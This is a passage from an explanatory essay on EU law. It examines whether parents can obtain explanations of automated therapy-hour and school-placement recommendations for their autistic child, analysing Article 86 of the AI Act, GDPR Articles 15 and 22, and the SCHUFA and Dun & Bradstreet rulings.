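A clinic's model that recommends 20 hours of therapy a week is probably a medical device under EU law if a company sells it for treating autism. Software that informs treatment decisions usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before the company can sell it. A device that needs this assessment because of its risks to health or safety is high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act, whether or not Annex III lists its use.

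The clinic's software must therefore meet the same requirements on instructions and human oversight, but Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. If the software is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, Owen's parents cannot use Article 86 to request an explanation of the 20 hours. This limit is hard to justify from their point of view, because a therapy schedule can affect a five-year-old as much as a school placement can.

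The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, provides for systems that fall under both annexes. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce those benefits and services. Suppose the company also designed the model for a public health insurer, which uses it to cut Owen's funding to 12 hours. His parents could then ask the insurer for an explanation under Article 86, even though they could not ask the clinic for one.

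Where social services or schools provide autism therapy, the company may say that its product is used to plan support, not to treat a medical condition. The product might then avoid both routes to high-risk status, unless it also had a use listed in Annex III.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

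| System or duty | Date |
|---|---|
| School tools listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Medical devices are still subject to the high-risk rules, though readers of an earlier proposal could have thought otherwise. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that only machinery has been removed from those rules.

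The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement is limited to Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Owen's parents could argue that they already have the right. The school could reply that Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which do not apply until December 2027.

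The school probably has the better argument. Apart from its bans on certain practices, the Act applies to high-risk systems placed on the market before the high-risk rules begin only if their design later changes significantly (Article 111). This would exclude any placement tool the school could be using today, and the exclusion may last for years at a private school that keeps the same product. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, although the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives 31 December 2030.

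### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers both schools and clinics. Under Article 15, Owen's parents can ask either for a copy of the personal data it holds about him, where the data came from and what it is used for. The organisation normally has a month to answer. If it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences for him.

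Article 22 restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses health data, which would include Owen's diagnosis. The organisation then needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

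Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, mentions a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions with significant effects and states that such decisions "should not concern a child". Recitals help judges interpret the law but are not binding on their own, so European data protection authorities do not read this one as an absolute ban. They advise organisations to generally avoid making such decisions about children, though an exception may be justified to protect a child's welfare.

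A clinic that let software set Owen's hours without human review would take a serious legal risk. His parents' consent might not remove that risk, because they may feel unable to refuse if he would otherwise lose his place.

### Whether a signature is enough

The data protection authorities' guidance on Article 22 says that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Most clinics would say that Article 22 does not apply because a clinician signs every plan, but a signature alone may not meet this standard.

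The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related argument in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not decided anything, while the bank could not explain how the agency had calculated it.

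The same gap could appear if an outside company calculates Owen's 20 hours and the clinic nearly always accepts its figures. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the company may have made the decision, even if the clinician signed the plan. The ruling concerned credit scores, so a court would still have to decide whether to extend it to therapy. If the clinic runs the software itself, a court could ask more directly whether the clinician really reviewed the plan.

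The Court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly", and a high acceptance rate can be misleading because it includes cases where the clinicians already agreed with the software. Suppose clinicians write down their own number of hours for 100 children before seeing the software's, and the two numbers are close for 60 children. The clinicians then sign the software's number for 95 children, including those 60. They have adopted the software's number in 35 of the 40 cases where they first disagreed, or 88 per cent. That figure is much better evidence of strong reliance than the 95 per cent acceptance rate.

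If Owen's clinician observes him, writes 12 hours, considers the software's 20 and settles on 14 for reasons she can give, her plan is very probably outside Article 22. If she signs 20 without opening his file, her signature probably does not take it outside. The first clinician protects him better, but her care also weakens his parents' right to learn how the software works:

| How the decision was made | Article 86 of the AI Act | GDPR right to the software's logic |
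|---|---|---|
| School, with real review | Yes, if the tool is listed and high-risk | Uncertain |
| School, with a token signature | Only for what the GDPR does not cover | Yes |
| Clinic, with real review | No, if the software is high-risk only as a device | Uncertain |
| Clinic, with a token signature | No, if the software is high-risk only as a device | Yes |

The "uncertain" entries come from the wording of Article 15, which requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. Parents could argue that other cases may qualify, but a clinic has no clear duty to provide the information in those cases. The clinic must still explain the treatment itself under national rules on informed consent.

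### What a meaningful explanation contains

The Court described such an explanation more fully in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, how it had reached the result.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

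This is a counterfactual test. For Owen, the toy formula for therapy hours gives:

| Information entered | Recommended hours |
|---|---|
| Six outbursts a day, language score of 10 | 20 |
| Two outbursts a day, language score of 10 | 14 |
| Six outbursts a day, language score of 50 | 16 |

If staff counted the outbursts during an unusually bad week, his parents could see that correcting the count might remove six hours. They could also work this out from the formula, because it is short, but not from the hundred trees in Forta's classifier. A Shapley chart could be part of the answer, but it doesn't directly show what would change the recommendation.

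The word "actually" matters most for language models. A company could not safely answer with the model's stated reasons, because they may not reflect how the model produced its output. It would do better to report the results of repeated counterfactual tests. A model trained on prescriptions could meet this requirement, as it could FDA's test for independent review, without any evidence that 20 hours was good for Owen.

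The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. A clinic that based Owen's recommended goals on those of three similar children could not simply refuse to explain the match to his parents, even though it could not give them those children's records.

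### Strong rights or weak ones

Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it entitles people only to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the "meaningful information" the GDPR requires must be useful enough for people to exercise their other rights. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling largely supports Selbst and Powles, though only for decisions that fall within Article 22.

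Opinions on Article 86 also differ. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, welcomes the right but expects it to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

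AlgoSoc is correct that the scope is narrow, and the exclusion of many medical devices narrows it further for children like Owen. But the right could matter a good deal in schools, because it covers decisions in which a person took part, the kind the GDPR is least likely to cover. BEUC's standard is a sensible reading of "meaningful", but it is not explicit in the text, so a court would have to adopt it.

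The law may also change. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case. The Commission has published its guidance on education only as a draft, and the final guidelines could draw the line between a learning companion and a placement tool differently.

For now, Owen's parents would do best to start with an ordinary Article 15 request to the clinic. The recommendation of 20 hours and the count of six outbursts are personal data about him, so the clinic should normally hand them over even if its clinician reviewed the plan carefully. His parents could then check the count against their own diary.
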